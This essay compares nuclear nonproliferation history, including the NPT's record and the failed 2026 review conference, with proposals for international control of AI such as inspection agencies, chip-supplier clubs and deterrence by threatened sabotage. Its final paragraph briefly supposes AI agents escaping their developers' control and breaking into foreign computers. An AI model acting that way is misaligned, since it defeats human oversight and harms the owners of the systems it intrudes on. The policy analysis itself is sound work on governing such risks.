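In March 1963 President John Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face 15, 20 or 25 nations with nuclear weapons. Today nine have them: the five that the NPT recognises, plus Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The difference does not measure the treaty's effect, because Kennedy was warning of what could happen if diplomacy failed. He was also thinking mainly of which countries would be able to build a bomb, not which would try. Miller lists 28 countries that had nuclear power programmes but did not pursue weapons between 1945 and 2009.

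Only four countries have built their first bomb since the NPT opened for signature. India, Pakistan and South Africa did so without joining, though South Africa later dismantled its weapons and joined. North Korea joined, cheated, and announced its withdrawal three years before it first tested a bomb. So no country has tested a bomb while accepting the treaty's obligations. This is weaker evidence that the treaty works than it seems, because a government that wants a bomb has good reason to stay out, and membership is therefore partly a sign of restraint that already existed. Iraq and Libya also ran secret weapons programmes while they were members.

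The treaty by itself probably explains only a modest part of the restraint. It contributed more by making the other tools work better. Inspectors had a legal right to enter, suppliers had a common condition for exports, and governments that wanted to impose sanctions could point to a rule the target had broken. Someone still had to persuade other states. In a 2024 H-Diplo roundtable on a book by the political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons, Miller finds her case that the United States remains at the centre of the nonproliferation regime compelling, but thinks she understates American coercion, for example at the 1995 conference where members extended the treaty indefinitely.

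Because of that extension, the failure of the May 2026 review conference does not change any state's legal duties. These conferences work by consensus, so a single dispute can prevent agreement. The 2015 conference failed over a proposed Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and the 2022 conference failed over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station.

The bargain behind the treaty is in worse condition. The nuclear powers have let New START lapse. Gibbons wants them to take their promise to disarm more seriously, but Miller sees no clear reason to expect that they will. American guarantees look less certain to allies, and polls in South Korea regularly find that about 70 per cent of people want their country to have its own bomb. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for promises that Russia later broke. A government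 that compares Libya, Ukraine and Iran with North Korea could reasonably conclude that having a finished bomb is safer than having an unfinished one or none. Withdrawals from the treaty would be a much more serious warning than another conference without a final text, and so far only North Korea has announced that it is withdrawing.

### Proposals for AI

The leading proposals for international control of AI each take a different part of the nuclear system as their model.

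| Proposal | Nuclear model | Nearest official step by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An IAEA for AI | An international inspection agency | In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI, neither with power to inspect |
| An NPT for AI | Technology in return for restraint | None close to it; the Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention protects human rights but does not limit who builds frontier AI |
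| A club of chip-producing states | The Nuclear Suppliers Group | American, Dutch and Japanese export controls, and the Pax Silica declaration of December 2025 |
| Deterrence by threatened sabotage | Mutual assured destruction | No government has announced such a policy |

An IAEA for AI would check that governments regulate their own developers and might inspect large data centres, but it could enforce only what states had already accepted. The IAEA spent its first decade largely promoting nuclear technology and inspecting a small number of reactors, and most of its present work comes from the NPT. Because the agency already existed, the treaty's negotiators could assign inspections to it, which is a good reason to train AI inspectors early. However, the political prospects for an international AI agency are poor. In September 2025 an American official told the UN Security Council that the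 United States rejected centralised international control of AI. Two months earlier, China had proposed a separate AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai.

Under Belfield's proposed NPT for AI, countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their rules for frontier AI. Nuclear suppliers could sell reactor fuel while withholding bomb-grade material, but AI suppliers can't separate safe products from dangerous ones as cleanly. A country that refuses the deal can still download an open-weight model, so it loses less than a country denied reactor fuel.

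The NPT also suited the superpowers because it left their own arsenals alone. A treaty that did the same for American and Chinese AI would do nothing about a dangerous system built in either country. The 2025 draft treaty against premature superintelligence would bind the leading countries too, but its negotiators would face the same problem that defeated the Baruch Plan, which was agreeing on the order of the steps. The country that is ahead gives up more at the start, and a rival could use a full list of its data centres to choose targets.

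A club of chip-producing states could start with a few governments and without China's agreement. Pax Silica, which the United States signed with Japan, South Korea and several other partners, already brings some of these states together, but it aims to secure their supply chains and doesn't limit what members may build. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a less encouraging precedent than it looks, because the Soviet Union was one of its seven founders and both blocs could therefore refuse the same customers. A chip club without China would give China another reason to make its own chips, and its members would have to refuse sales that the United States has recently allowed.

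Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to deter each other without a treaty. Each would watch the others' AI projects and threaten to disrupt any attempt at dominance, first with covert cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with strikes on data centres. This approach is appealing because it doesn't require rivals to trust each other. However, nuclear deterrence threatens punishment for an attack that everyone can see, whereas here a government would have to judge from intelligence whether a rival's training run had become intolerable. General Groves relied on similar evidence and misjudged Germany's bomb programme for more than a year. Iraq, Syria and Iran also had no nuclear weapons when their enemies attacked them, but the United States and China do. Governments that expect sabotage will also hide and disperse their data centres, which would make inspections harder to arrange.

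A much smaller agreement would avoid most of these problems. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once about any accident or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. The agreement needed no inspectors, because each side gained by warning the other before the other mistook an accident for an attack. American and Chinese leaders already agreed on a narrow point in November 2024, when they stated that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They could promise in the same way to tell each other at once about AI agents that escape their developers' control and break into computers abroad.
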